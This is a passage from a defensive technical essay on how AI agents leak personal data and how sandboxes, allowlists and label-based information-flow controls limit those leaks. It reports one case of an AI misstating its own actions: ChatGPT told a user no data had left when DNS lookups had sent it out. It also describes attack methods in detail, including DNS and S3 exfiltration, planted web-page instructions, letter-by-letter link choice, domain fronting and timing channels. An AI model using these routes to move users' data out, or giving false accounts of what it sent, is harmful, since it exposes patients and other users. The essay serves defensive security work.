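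Agents that can run code are especially exposed to this. ChatGPT runs the Python code it writes in a sandbox, an isolated environment that OpenAI said could not make direct outbound requests. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, 2026) showed that the sandbox could still look up domain names. The security company's researchers built a custom version of ChatGPT that posed as a personal doctor. A user uploaded lab results containing the patient's name and described some symptoms. The assistant gave an ordinary medical answer, while the researchers' server received the patient's identity and the assessment.

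ChatGPT showed no approval request, and when the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, it answered that it had not. According to Check Point Research, the model operated as if the sandbox could not send data, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer that needed the user's consent. An agent's account of what it has sent is therefore poor evidence, even without any intent to deceive.

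OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem internally. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. Check Point published its findings on 30 March. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously.

Two security teams found the same weakness in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for building and running agents. Its Code Interpreter runs code for agents. Customers can give the interpreter full internet access, put it in a sandbox, or use VPC mode, which connects it to a private network they configure. AWS originally advertised the sandbox as providing "complete isolation with no external access".

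BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) describes a first test in which researchers told the sandbox to contact a server they controlled. The command appeared to fail, and a connection log would have recorded it as blocked, but the DNS lookup that preceded it had already reached the researchers.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reached the same finding in a different way. The researchers noticed that the sandbox held an address for uploading logs to S3, Amazon's file storage service. The sandbox had to be able to look up domain names to use that address. They found that it could also look up Google's domain name, although it could not connect to Google. They then confirmed that lookups reached their own name server.

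The fix took more than seven months:

- **1 September 2025:** BeyondTrust reports the problem to AWS, which reproduces it three days later.
- **1 November:** AWS deploys a first fix. By 17 November it has withdrawn the fix and is working on a more robust one. Unit 42 sends in its own report that day.
- **23 December:** AWS tells BeyondTrust that it will change the documentation instead of fixing the problem.
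- **16 March 2026:** BeyondTrust publishes its findings. Unit 42 follows on 7 April.
- **15 April:** AWS closes the channel.

Before the final fix, AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected" and that the sandbox allowed DNS lookups so that it could use S3. The explanation is reasonable, but S3 needs only a small set of names, and the sandbox could look up any name. AWS's *Resource management* now describes the sandbox as having limited external access, for S3.

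How much an attacker could take depended on what the code was allowed to read. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter kit let the interpreter read every S3 file and every stored secret in the customer's account. In a demonstration, its researchers extracted a test file of customer names, phone numbers and partial social security numbers. Unit 42 adds that customers often give a sandboxed interpreter permissions they would never give one with open internet access, because they trust the sandbox. A sandbox with unreliable network limits can therefore do more harm than open access that customers know about.

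Replies to DNS lookups can also carry data into the sandbox. BeyondTrust and Check Point both used them to send commands to the sandbox and take control of it. Check Point notes that these commands bypassed the model's safety checks because they never passed through the chat.

AWS had told customers who wanted complete isolation to use VPC mode. Gębala, in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, found on 26 April 2026 that DNS lookups still got out in that mode unless the customer had added a DNS firewall, which restricts which names a resolver will look up. Customers who switched to VPC mode without adding the firewall may now be less well protected against this channel than those who stayed in the sandbox.

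### Email and chat messages

An email reply can disclose more than the agent writes, because it may include the earlier messages and go to everyone copied on them. Agents usually send email by calling a mail provider over HTTP, which then delivers it over SMTP. A firewall that allows the mail provider therefore cannot distinguish an email to an intended recipient from one to a stranger. The provider's log and the sent folder record the recipient only after the email is sent.

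A gate can check recipients if it knows about every tool that sends email. GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-gqqj-85qm-8qhf* (2026) reproduces a user's report of a case where that condition was not met. The user was running OpenAI's coding agent Codex through Paperclip, a program that manages agents, and had connected Gmail to ChatGPT but not to Paperclip or separately to Codex. The agent inherited the connection anyway and sent a real email from the user's account. After the user intervened, further emails went out to retract the first.

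This is one user's account, but it shows why a list of the tools an organisation deliberately installed is not enough. The clinic would have to check which tools each agent can call when it runs. It would also have to check which mailbox settings an agent can change, because an automatic forwarding rule keeps sending out email after the agent loses its tools.

The recipients of a chat message are less definite, because everyone in the channel can read it, often including guests from other companies and people who join later. A gate that checks the channel's name therefore also needs to check its current members.

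### Permitted services that outsiders can read

The AgentCore sandbox could still reach S3 after AWS closed the DNS channel. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* confirms that other names no longer resolve, but shows that S3 access was enough to get data out. S3 stores files in buckets, each owned by an AWS customer. From inside the sandbox, the researcher Nigel Sood could read and write files in another organisation's bucket. If that bucket was public, the interpreter needed no AWS permissions.

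Anyone can open an S3 bucket, so an attacker can have the sandboxed code write data to the attacker's own bucket and then read it there. A filter that checks only whether traffic goes to S3 allows this traffic. Sood also used the bucket to send commands to the sandbox, and found this much easier than using DNS.

Sonrai Security does not call this a vulnerability, because AWS intended the sandbox to reach S3 and cannot know which buckets a customer needs. Sonrai advises customers to use VPC mode and list the permitted buckets there. Permissions for any other service with many customers, such as a code repository, a document editor or a file-sharing site, likewise have to name the account or folder, since the attacker may well have an account there too.

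On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research described a shared service of this kind inside ChatGPT, through which data passed between different users' sandboxes. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that the sandboxes could not contact each other directly, but all of them could reach an internal service for software packages. The service let a sandbox attach notes to a package, and any other sandbox could read them.

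The attack needed an instruction planted in the victim's chat. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*, ChatGPT then answered the victim's visible question while it fetched a hidden command from the shared service, carried it out and returned the result through the same service. In the demonstration, it retrieved data from the victim's Gmail. A monitor on OpenAI's internet connection would have missed the transfer between sandboxes because it took place on OpenAI's own systems. ThreatCluster's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Enables Gmail Data Theft via Hidden Channel* (2026) says OpenAI has since shut down the internal service.

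As with the tickets in the ServiceNow attack, defenders need to check who can read what an agent writes, even inside the system.

### Arguments to outside tools and agents

When an agent calls an outside tool, the tool's operator receives all the arguments, which are the values the agent fills in. If the clinic's drug-interaction service had a free-text "notes" field, an agent could send an entire record in it. Messages to an outside agent are even harder to limit because they can contain long texts and files.

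A firewall records these calls as encrypted traffic to an approved company. The best record is the host's own log, which records tool calls before they are encrypted. But that log then contains personal data, and if the clinic stores it with an outside monitoring service, that service receives the data too. Even a tool installed on the clinic's own machines may send its arguments to a supplier, and the host's log then shows only a local call.

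Developers can connect a customised ChatGPT to outside services through a feature called Actions. Check Point Research describes a dialog that shows the user where the data will go and what it contains before the user decides whether to allow the transfer. This is a good design for transfers that users can understand. It would help less with data that the model has already converted into an unreadable string, or with one of several page requests that each look harmless. The dialog also depends on the system recognising that a transfer is about to happen, and the system failed to do so when data left the Python sandbox through DNS.

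### The limits of inspecting one request at a time

A gate that examines each request separately is still useful because it can refuse an unknown destination, an attachment or a recognisable name. Better pattern matching would also catch some of the data that models disguise. But no filter of this kind can stop ZombieAgent from leaking data through its choice of addresses if it would allow each address on its own. The same problem arises when an agent splits a secret over several requests. To limit either kind of leak, the gate has to record the whole session and restrict how many requests the agent makes, how many options it has, or what may influence its choice.

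Computer scientists studied this problem long before AI agents existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Even if the customer blocks the program's access to files and messages, it could hide information in the amount of a bill it legitimately sends its owner. It could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, which another program can measure. Lampson called this second kind of route a covert channel, meaning one not intended for transferring information at all.

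An agent's search query is like the bill in Lampson's example, which is supposed to carry information but can carry the wrong information. The time between two page requests is a covert channel in Lampson's sense. For both kinds of channel, he proposed letting the customer decide what goes into the channel, so that the program cannot vary it to send a message. An agent's host can do something similar by fixing a request before the agent reads any private data. If the clinic's web agent always opens the same page for the hospital's opening hours, only one request is possible, so it can carry at most log₂ 1 = 0 bits, apart from its timing.

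Step 3 cannot work that way, because the query has to depend on the record. Suppose the clinic's gate accepts only queries that name one of 2,000 drugs and one of 500 procedures. That allows a million different queries, so each can carry up to 20 bits, and a date of birth needs only about 15. If an attacker can influence the agent and read its queries, the agent could therefore send a patient's date of birth encoded as a valid query about the wrong drug. The clinic can prevent this by having ordinary code, rather than the model, copy the drug and procedure from the record into the query. The query's text would then reveal only the drug and the procedure, which the service needs.

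The query's timing could still leak data. If the model decides when to send the query, and the recipient can tell which second of a given minute it arrives in, the delay can carry almost six bits. Sending queries at fixed times would remove most of that leak, though some queries would have to wait. The clinic could reasonably ignore such a small leak for a single referral, but leaks add up if an attacker's instructions persist across sessions, as they did in ChatGPT's memory. A limit that resets each session slows the leak but doesn't cap the total.

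## Network limits fixed before the work starts

Before a session begins, a designer can decide where agents may send requests and have ordinary code enforce that decision until the session ends. These limits work even if nobody notices that an agent has read a patient's record or that a web page contains planted instructions. They also apply to agents that no one has attacked. They protect personal data only if they cover every route out and no permitted destination passes the data on.

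### A proxy that refuses by default

The agent's tools usually run in a sandbox whose only connection to the outside is a proxy, a program that passes on requests. The proxy refuses any request that is not on an allowlist, a policy known as default deny. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the proxy runs outside the sandbox, so code that the agent writes cannot easily change the proxy's settings.

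The simplest allowlist names hosts, such as the hospital's website. A list without image-hosting sites would have stopped OpenAI's agents from posting ChatGPT users' images there. A host list protects much less if outsiders can also use the host. Docker, which makes software for isolating programs, warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com permits access to everything on it, including anything any user has uploaded.

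NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* describes OpenShell, a sandbox that allows narrower lists. It can let only particular programs reach a host, and restrict them to particular paths (the part of an address after the host name) and types of request. A software installer could then reach a package site while a script the agent has just written could not. The script might still get data out by running the installer.

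NVIDIA also suggests allowing GET requests, which read pages, and blocking POST and PUT requests, which upload data. This prevents large uploads, but an agent can still leak data in the URL of a GET request, so the rules also have to limit the URL's path and query parameters. The page promotes an NVIDIA product and reports no tests.

TLS encryption hides the path in each request, so the proxy has to be a TLS-terminating one, which decrypts each request, checks its path and encrypts it again. Because this proxy handles patients' details in readable form, the clinic has to protect it as carefully as the records themselves.

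Claude Code's built-in proxy does not decrypt traffic. Anthropic says it relies on the host name supplied by the program in the sandbox. That program could name a permitted host and then, inside the encrypted connection, request a different site on the same network, a trick called domain fronting. Anthropic advises customers who need stronger guarantees to use a TLS-terminating proxy.

The designer also has to restrict name resolution, because the AgentCore sandbox leaked data through DNS lookups even when the subsequent connections failed. The safest arrangement gives the sandbox no resolver. Programs pass the host name to the proxy, which looks it up only if it is on the allowlist. NVIDIA says that OpenShell blocks unlisted destinations before a connection is established, but this does not guarantee that it blocks them before a DNS lookup. Allowing only exact host names is safer than allowing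 every subdomain of a domain, because a subdomain can carry data.

Limits enforced by a proxy don't affect traffic that bypasses it. GitHub says the firewall for its Copilot coding agent covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, not MCP servers or the steps that set up the agent's environment. An MCP mail server could therefore contact a host that the firewall blocks for command-line processes.

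When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub posts a warning on the pull request (the page where developers review a proposed change), showing the blocked address and the command responsible. This helps the defender spot an attack. But if the agent had put personal data in the address, the warning would show that data to everyone who can read the pull request, which on a public project is anyone. Logs of blocked requests therefore need the same access limits as the data the requests might contain.

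### Testing an allowlist against instructions to the model

An easier alternative is to tell the model to ignore instructions in web pages. Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay compared the two approaches in *Silent Egress* (2026). They built an agent on qwen2.5:7b, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and ran it on local machines with invented secrets.

In each run the user asked for a summary of a web page. The program around the model fetched the page and added its contents to the model's context, which already held the secrets. Text planted in the page told the agent to send a secret to the attacker's server. The researchers varied three things:

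- **Location of the planted text:** the page's title, its description, its body or the text of a link.
- **Delivery:** a direct link to the page, or a chain of redirects.
- **Form of the leak:** the whole secret in one request, or four pieces in separate requests.

The experiment tested each of the 16 combinations 30 times, or 480 runs in total. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of them, or 88.1%. In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer gave the user no sign that anything had gone wrong, so a monitor that checked only answers would have missed nearly all of them. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

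Adding up the results by type shows that the agent contacted the server in 238 of the 240 runs where it was asked for the whole secret, and in 185 of the 240 where it was asked for pieces. Some of these requests did not contain the secret, so the paper also reports Leak@*k*, the share of runs in which any sensitive fragment appears in the first *k* requests. Splitting the secret lowered Leak@1 from 0.967 to 0.263, which the paper presents as evidence that split leaks are harder to detect.

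The paper reports a Leak@1 of 0.263 and a Leak@3 of 0.158 for split secrets. Under its own definition, Leak@3 cannot be lower than Leak@1, because any run with a fragment in its first request also has a fragment in its first three. At least one of the figures is therefore wrong or measures something else. The paper also defines a measure of how often all the pieces arrive but reports no result for it. Splitting a secret can defeat a filter that checks one request at a time, but this experiment does not reliably show how often an agent would succeed.

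For the defence test, Lan and colleagues used only the simplest attack, with the planted text in the body of the page, a direct link and the whole secret in one request. They ran each condition 30 times.

| Defence | Agent tried to contact the attacker | Request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt forbidding instructions from web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
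| That system prompt and the tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist of four hosts | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Block on words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Block on random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The test's design nearly guaranteed the allowlist's perfect score, because the code refused every domain not on the list and the researchers chose an attacker's domain that was clearly not on it. The agent's behavior is more informative. It tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, so the allowlist alone prevented the leak. The test did not include an attacker with an account at a permitted service.

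The filters' results are harder to interpret. A filter that checks a request after the model has written it should not affect how often the model attempts exfiltration, yet attempts fell to 23.3% with the word filter and to zero with the filter for random-looking strings. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such strings while the monitoring was active, but they don't describe the model receiving any information about the filter. The block on suspicious addresses also rejected any path containing "collect", a word that appears in the paper's example of an attack.

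The 88.1% rate is not a good estimate for current agents. The model was small, the secrets were already in its context, and its system prompt contained little beyond the format for calling tools. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that these choices favoured the attacker and that they did not test other models or DNS. They argue that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better.

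Willison's collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* reports an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026 of three recent Claude models in Claude Code. None of the 720 injection attempts succeeded. The agents ran in auto mode, which replaces most requests for the user's approval with automated checks. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could stop a malicious software package from sending data out. An allowlist would not depend on the model's ability to resist injection, but it would also fail if the package used a permitted host.

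### Permitted destinations that pass data on

Several products have leaked data through destinations on their own allowlists. Willison describes three:

- **Claude Cowork**, Anthropic's agent for general office work, could reach only a fixed set of domains by default. One of them was Anthropic's own API, the service through which programs use Claude. In January 2026, PromptArmor showed that planted text could make the agent upload the user's files there under the attacker's account, where the attacker could collect them.
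- **Google Antigravity**, a coding tool, restricted its browser to a default list. The list included a site where anyone can create an address and see the requests that arrive at it.
- **Salesforce Agentforce** could load images only from trusted domains, but the registration of one of those domains had lapsed. Researchers registered it and received the email addresses of potential customers in their server's log.

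Each failure needs a different fix. Salesforce had to audit its list because an entry that was safe when added may later belong to someone else. Google needed to check who can read data sent to each host on its list. Neither check would have protected Claude Cowork, because Anthropic controls its own API. The gate there has to verify which account a request uses, as with the S3 buckets. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes an attack that used the same Anthropic file service from an ordinary Claude chat, so the weakness affected more than one product.

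Restricting recipients can fail in a similar way. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents email the user's own inbox without approval, and those emails could include images from outside websites. When the user opened a message, the request for an image could send an attacker a link to the user's files. The clinic should therefore have its mail agent send plain text, even to staff.

Redirects can also get past a gate that checks only the address in the agent's tool call. OpenAI points out that a link can start on a trusted site and immediately forward the visitor elsewhere. The gate will approve the trusted site and miss the second request. A proxy can check every request, but only if the tool that follows the redirects runs inside the sandbox.

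In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight coding agents and found that four, in their default settings, allowed data exfiltration without asking the user.

An allowlist can also grow during a session. Claude Code's sandbox notifies the user when a program tries to reach a new destination, and the user can refuse, allow it once or add it permanently. This is convenient, but people approve too much. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid developers each encountered a clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests, and only 13.6% refused it. The study tested commands rather than destinations, but it gives little reason to think users would examine an unfamiliar host name more carefully. For agents that handle personal data, an administrator should add new hosts between sessions.

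### Rules on which addresses an agent may open

An agent that does general research needs more sites than anyone can list in advance. OpenAI found that strict lists of trusted sites produce frequent false alarms, which can train people to click through warnings. ChatGPT instead checks each address against a record of public pages, which an OpenAI crawler compiles without access to anyone's conversations. It opens an address automatically only if that exact address is already in the record. Otherwise, it looks for another site or asks the user.

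If an agent has just put a patient's name into a web address, that address will almost certainly be missing from the crawler's index, so the rule stops the simplest leaks. It also interrupts some harmless browsing, because some websites opt out of OpenAI's index and OpenAI asks users to confirm every link to those sites.

The rule does not stop an agent from spelling out data by choosing among indexed pages, as in ZombieAgent. Embrace The Red notes that anyone with a fairly large blog probably already has enough indexed pages to do this. It also warns that some OpenAI developers may not know to apply the rule. ChatGPT's apps for macOS and iOS lacked an earlier version of it.

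Anthropic uses a different rule for Claude's web fetch tool. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for instance in the user's message or in a search result, and not ones it has composed itself. If a planted instruction tells Claude to add the user's answers to the end of an attacker's address, the tool refuses to open the resulting address because it is new.

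The rule also allowed addresses found on pages that Claude had already fetched. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul exploited this:

1. Paul set up a website that showed special text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. The text said that AI assistants had to sign in by giving their user's name.
2. The page offered one link for each letter of the alphabet. Claude opened the link for the first letter of the name.
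3. The next page offered another set of links, and Claude continued letter by letter while the site recorded its choices.

Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, which were in Claude's memory of earlier chats. Every address had appeared on a page that Claude had fetched, so none of the requests broke the rule. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally and did not pay a bounty. It fixed the problem by stopping the tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

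The repair makes the tool less useful. If a search finds the hospital's home page but not its page of opening hours, Claude can no longer follow a link from one to the other. Claude can still choose among the links in search results, and an attacker could exploit that choice, but would have to get suitable pages into those results, which is harder than publishing them on a website.

Developers who use the tool through Anthropic's API should check which version of the rule applies to them, because the documentation cited above still lists earlier fetch results as a permitted source. The documentation also warns of "residual risk" and recommends using the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data. Developers can cap the number of fetches, but there is no default cap.

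A cap on the number of fetches helps less than it seems to, because the attacker decides how many links each page has. If each page has 1,000 links, an agent can leak a nine-digit number in three fetches, so the developer also has to restrict which domains the agent can reach.

The rule also has a weakness in multi-agent systems. It treats addresses in the user's message as safe because a person supplied them, but when a coordinator delegates a search, its instruction may reach the web agent in place of a user's message. A coordinator that has seen a patient's record could then compose an address containing the patient's name, and the web agent's tool would accept it. Addresses returned by the developer's own tools pose the same problem, because one of those tools may relay text from another agent. Anthropic now offers a setting to refuse addresses found only in those tools' results. For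 messages between agents, the host has to record whether a person or a model wrote each address.

The rule must also cover tools that can open web addresses but are labeled as something else, such as search. Willison reports that Abi Raghuram found one in Notion, an app for shared notes and documents, in September 2025. Its web search tool accepted a full address as a query, so text hidden in a PDF could make the tool send a client list to an attacker's site.

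### Cached pages and Lockdown Mode

An agent can read a stored copy of a web page without sending the site anything. The site's owner then cannot see which pages the agent opens or in what order, so the attacks by Radware and Paul would both fail. This holds only if a missing page produces an error instead of a live request, and if an agent's request never causes the cache to refresh a page. Claude's web fetch tool also stores pages, but it does so to save time, so it does not offer this protection.

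Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, uses cached pages. OpenAI announced it in February 2026 for organisations with especially security-conscious staff (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*) and began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists what the setting does and doesn't change.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
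|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only, which may be out of date |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Images from the web | ChatGPT does not retrieve them, and may not display images in ordinary replies |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Users cannot approve network access |
| Files for data analysis | ChatGPT cannot download them, but users can upload them |
| Apps on personal and small business accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections |
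| Apps in managed workspaces | Administrators decide, and apps do not switch off automatically |
| Memory, file uploads and sharing of conversations | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex, the coding agent | Unchanged |

The mode stops data from leaving but doesn't prevent prompt injection. A planted instruction in a cached page or an uploaded file can still lead ChatGPT to give a wrong answer. If the clinic's staff asked about a drug interaction, a wrong answer could hurt the patient even if no data left.

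The risk of exfiltration depends largely on which apps an organisation leaves enabled. OpenAI advises administrators against using any untrusted apps, and against letting trusted apps write data where an outsider might see it. It rates reading from a trusted app as a medium risk, because the app can supply sensitive data even if it cannot send any out. The advice is sensible, but administrators must still work out who can see the effects of each action. In the ServiceNow attack, for example, an ordinary ticket update disclosed protected text.

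Lockdown Mode does not cover Codex, which has separate internet access settings that let developers list permitted domains and types of request. Turning on Lockdown Mode alone therefore leaves an organisation's coding agents as exposed as before.

Users of personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat, which helps when a task needs live pages, but memory still works across chats. ChatGPT could save a medical detail from a protected chat and use it in an unprotected one, where it can send live requests. Someone who relies on the mode to protect personal data should also turn off memory, or at least avoid turning the mode off for individual chats.

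Willison (2026) approves of the design because ordinary code enforces the limits and an attacker cannot lift them through persuasion. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against determined attackers. OpenAI says the mode may still leave a risk of leaks through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

### The cost of one setting for the whole session

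Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said that Lockdown Mode costs some functionality and is "not meant for everyone". A user who turns it on to discuss a medical report also loses deep research for planning a holiday until they turn it off. Any limit that holds for a whole session has the same problem, because the limit has to be strict enough for the most sensitive data the agents might read.

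The clinic could choose these limits for its four agents:

| Agent | Fixed limit | Harmless work it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Records agent | No network access | Looking up an unfamiliar abbreviation online |
| Web agent | Cached pages of the hospital's website, and one type of query to a drug database | Comparing waiting times at other hospitals |
| Mail agent | Plain-text email to the hospital's referral desk | Ordering supplies |
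| Coordinator | Internal messages only, with no links or images in its reports | Giving staff a link to the hospital's map |

These limits would let the referral go ahead and would close most of the routes described so far. Even in permitted messages, though, the mail agent could send the referral desk another patient's record, and the drug query could carry data the service does not need.

Fixed limits would also hamper the clinic's other work. The tasks in the last column don't involve patient data, but the clinic would have to do them by hand or ask an administrator to widen the list. If administrators grant enough of these requests, the limits will no longer protect the referral.

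The clinic could keep two configurations, a strict one for sessions that involve patients and a looser one for everything else. Someone would have to choose the right one at the start of each session, which is easy for a referral but harder for open-ended work. A receptionist might first ask which local hospitals offer a procedure, and ten minutes later ask the same agents to check a patient's record. If the session started under the looser limits, those limits would still apply when the records agent opened the file.

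## How a system knows that personal data has been read

If the clinic starts a session under loose limits, the system has to tighten them when the records agent opens a patient's file. Ordinary code has to detect this, because a planted instruction may already be influencing the model. The code can check which tool the agent called, a label on the returned data, or the text itself.

| Trigger | Who sets it up | What it misses | What it flags needlessly |
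|---|---|---|---|
| Label on a tool, so that any call to the records database counts | The tool's developer or an administrator, once per tool | Personal data from a tool labelled harmless, such as a shared calendar | Calls that return nothing personal, such as a count of free appointments |
| Label on a record or field | Whoever runs the database, and whoever writes the code that passes labels on | Unlabelled copies, and details that staff type into a request | Harmless parts of a labelled record, such as the clinic's own phone number |
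| Detector that searches text | A supplier or security team, which chooses the patterns and thresholds | Data with no recognisable form, such as the name of a patient's drug | Names that need no protection, such as a surgeon's on the hospital's website |

### Labels on tools

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a gate between an MCP host and its servers. Each tool has a high or low confidentiality label for the data it reads and another for the places it writes to. The tool's developer supplies the labels, and the administrator who deploys the tool can change them. A session starts at the low level unless the user declares it high, and the gate updates the level after each tool call.

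Ntousakis tried SAMOS on a known attack against GitHub's MCP server. The attacker files a problem report in a public code repository, and the report contains instructions to read the developer's other repositories and describe them in a public file. The developer then asks an agent to deal with the open reports. SAMOS marks the session low when the agent lists the public reports, then blocks the agent from opening a private repository.

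The gate in this case blocks the private read rather than the public write that would have leaked the data. That suits a developer who only wanted help with public reports. In the clinic, the same rule would forbid step 2 of the referral, because the web agent has already visited the hospital's public website. A trigger for a lock should allow the read, raise the session's confidentiality level to high, and then refuse writes to low-confidentiality places. SAMOS lets administrators add policies, so the clinic could write this rule, but the case study does not test it. The clinic would also have to give its page-fetching tool a low write label.

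Tool labels work badly when one tool returns both private and public data. GitHub's file-reading tool, for example, reads files from both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests either having the tool return a label with each result or splitting it into a public tool and a private one. The clinic's mailbox search has the same problem because it returns both patients' letters and suppliers' newsletters. A high label would trigger the lock even when the search returned only a newsletter, and a low label would fail to trigger it when the search returned a patient's letter.

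The only evidence for SAMOS is this one case, with no benchmark. The design also depends on accurate tool labels, and a malicious supplier could give a tool a false one. The gate checks only MCP traffic, so if the host has a built-in tool for opening files, an agent could use it to read a record without triggering the gate.

### Labels on records and fields

FlowSeal, a system described in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), registers sensitive records before the agents start work. Each entry holds the text, the person it concerns, its category and the parties who may receive it. The clinic could register the patient's record and list its own staff and the hospital's referral desk as permitted recipients.

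Labels can also be narrower than a record. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system in which a tool's result can carry one label for everything or a separate label for each field. The clinic could then let a drug database receive the drug field but not the patient's name. Zhou and Zhang note that FIDES relies on trusted code around each tool to assign the labels. The label is sometimes a guess. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely.

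Labels on database records don't cover personal data that enters another way. FIDES treats the user's message as public by default. If a receptionist asks the agents to refer a named patient for heart surgery, the name and the condition enter the context with a public label before any agent opens the database. The clinic should change that default for staff requests and uploaded files. It also has to store the label with anything an agent saves to memory, or the data will be unlabelled when an agent retrieves it in a later session.

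### Detectors that search text

A detector looks for patterns, such as a nine-digit number, or uses a trained model to recognise names. It does not depend on tool suppliers and can check the receptionist's message as easily as a database record. Detectors work better on incoming text than on outgoing text. In ShadowLeak, the agent disguised an employee's details before sending them, but they were still legible when it read them in the mailbox.

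Detectors miss many leaks. On the AgentLeak benchmark, pattern matching caught 8% of leaks, and adding entity recognition, which picks out names of people and places, raised that to 18%. Records are probably easier to recognise when an agent first reads them, but a detector still can't link a drug name to a patient unless it also has the patient's record.

FlowSeal's checker is a separate language model that receives the proposed output and every registered record that may have affected it, and returns only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". According to *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, access to the records lets the checker catch paraphrases and coded references that a filter on outgoing text would miss. The checker can still make mistakes, and it depends on someone having registered the records.

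A detector is safest when it can add labels but not remove them. A false alarm then prevents some useful work, and a miss leaves the system no worse off than without the detector. If the detector can also clear text as harmless, one missed name can restore network access. Costa and colleagues mention a similar option for planted instructions, where a document counts as trusted once a classifier has passed it, but they warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee.

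### The join of two labels

Once labelled data enters an agent's context, the system must decide what else should carry the label. The usual method goes back to Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). A lattice is a set of labels with an order, ⊑, where *a* ⊑ *b* means that *b* is at least as restrictive as *a*. Any two labels have a join, *a* ⊔ *b*, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

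The simplest lattice for confidentiality has two labels, L for public and H for secret, with L ⊑ H. L ⊔ L = L, but L ⊔ H = H and H ⊔ H = H, so one secret input makes the result secret.

FIDES applies the join throughout the agent loop:

1. The system keeps one label for the agent's whole context, which starts as public and trusted.
2. When a message or tool result arrives, the context's label becomes the join of its old label and the new item's label.
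3. Anything the model then writes gets the context's label, because the system cannot tell which parts of the context the model used.
4. If the model requests a tool call, ordinary code checks the labels on the call and its arguments, and runs the call only if the policy admits them.
5. The tool's result gets the join of the labels on the call, the arguments and the data the tool read. The loop then returns to step 2.

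The table shows how these rules apply to the clinic's referral, treating the four agents as if they shared one context. The policy allows a call if the call's label ⊑ its destination's label.

| Step | Label on the call | Label of the destination | Decision | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up opening hours | L | L (public website) | Allow | L ⊔ L = L |
| 2. Read the patient's record | L | H (clinic's database) | Allow | L ⊔ H = H |
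| 3. Check the drug online | H | L (public website) | Refuse | H |
| 4. Email the referral | H | L (outside address) | Refuse | H |
| 5. Report to staff | H | H (clinic staff) | Allow | H |

The patient's record is safe, but the patient gets no referral, because two levels cannot distinguish the hospital, which may receive the record, from other outsiders, who may not. FIDES therefore also supports labels that list the permitted readers. When a text is made from two sources, the join of their labels is the intersection of the two lists, so only someone allowed to read both sources may read the text. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of the two.

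Suppose the clinic's staff and the hospital's referral desk may read this patient's record, but only staff may read another patient's. The policy allows an email only if every recipient may read all the records used to write it. The agent can send the referral desk an email based on the right record, but the policy blocks the email if the agent has mixed in the other patient's record. A fixed list of approved recipients that included the referral desk would have allowed both emails.

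FIDES also labels data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U, and tracks these labels alongside confidentiality. The hospital's web page is public but untrusted, so the context is (U, L) after step 1 and (U, H) after step 2. If the policy requires a trusted context for sending an email, an instruction planted in the web page can't make the agent send one, even though the agent read the page before the record. The same requirement also blocks the genuine referral.

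### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. The attacker, who is assumed to know which tools the agent has, plants instructions in data the agent reads. They compared FIDES with a basic agent that puts every tool result straight into its context.

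With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With policy checks, none succeeded against either. These counts exclude some attacks that AgentDojo's automatic scoring had recorded as successes, including three against FIDES with checks on. In some of these cases, the policy had blocked the call. In others, the attacker only changed the text the user saw, for instance by inserting a travel recommendation. The policies therefore stopped forbidden actions, but attackers could still influence the agent's answers.

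The next table shows the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack. It includes OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and the last column is the plain average of the four settings.

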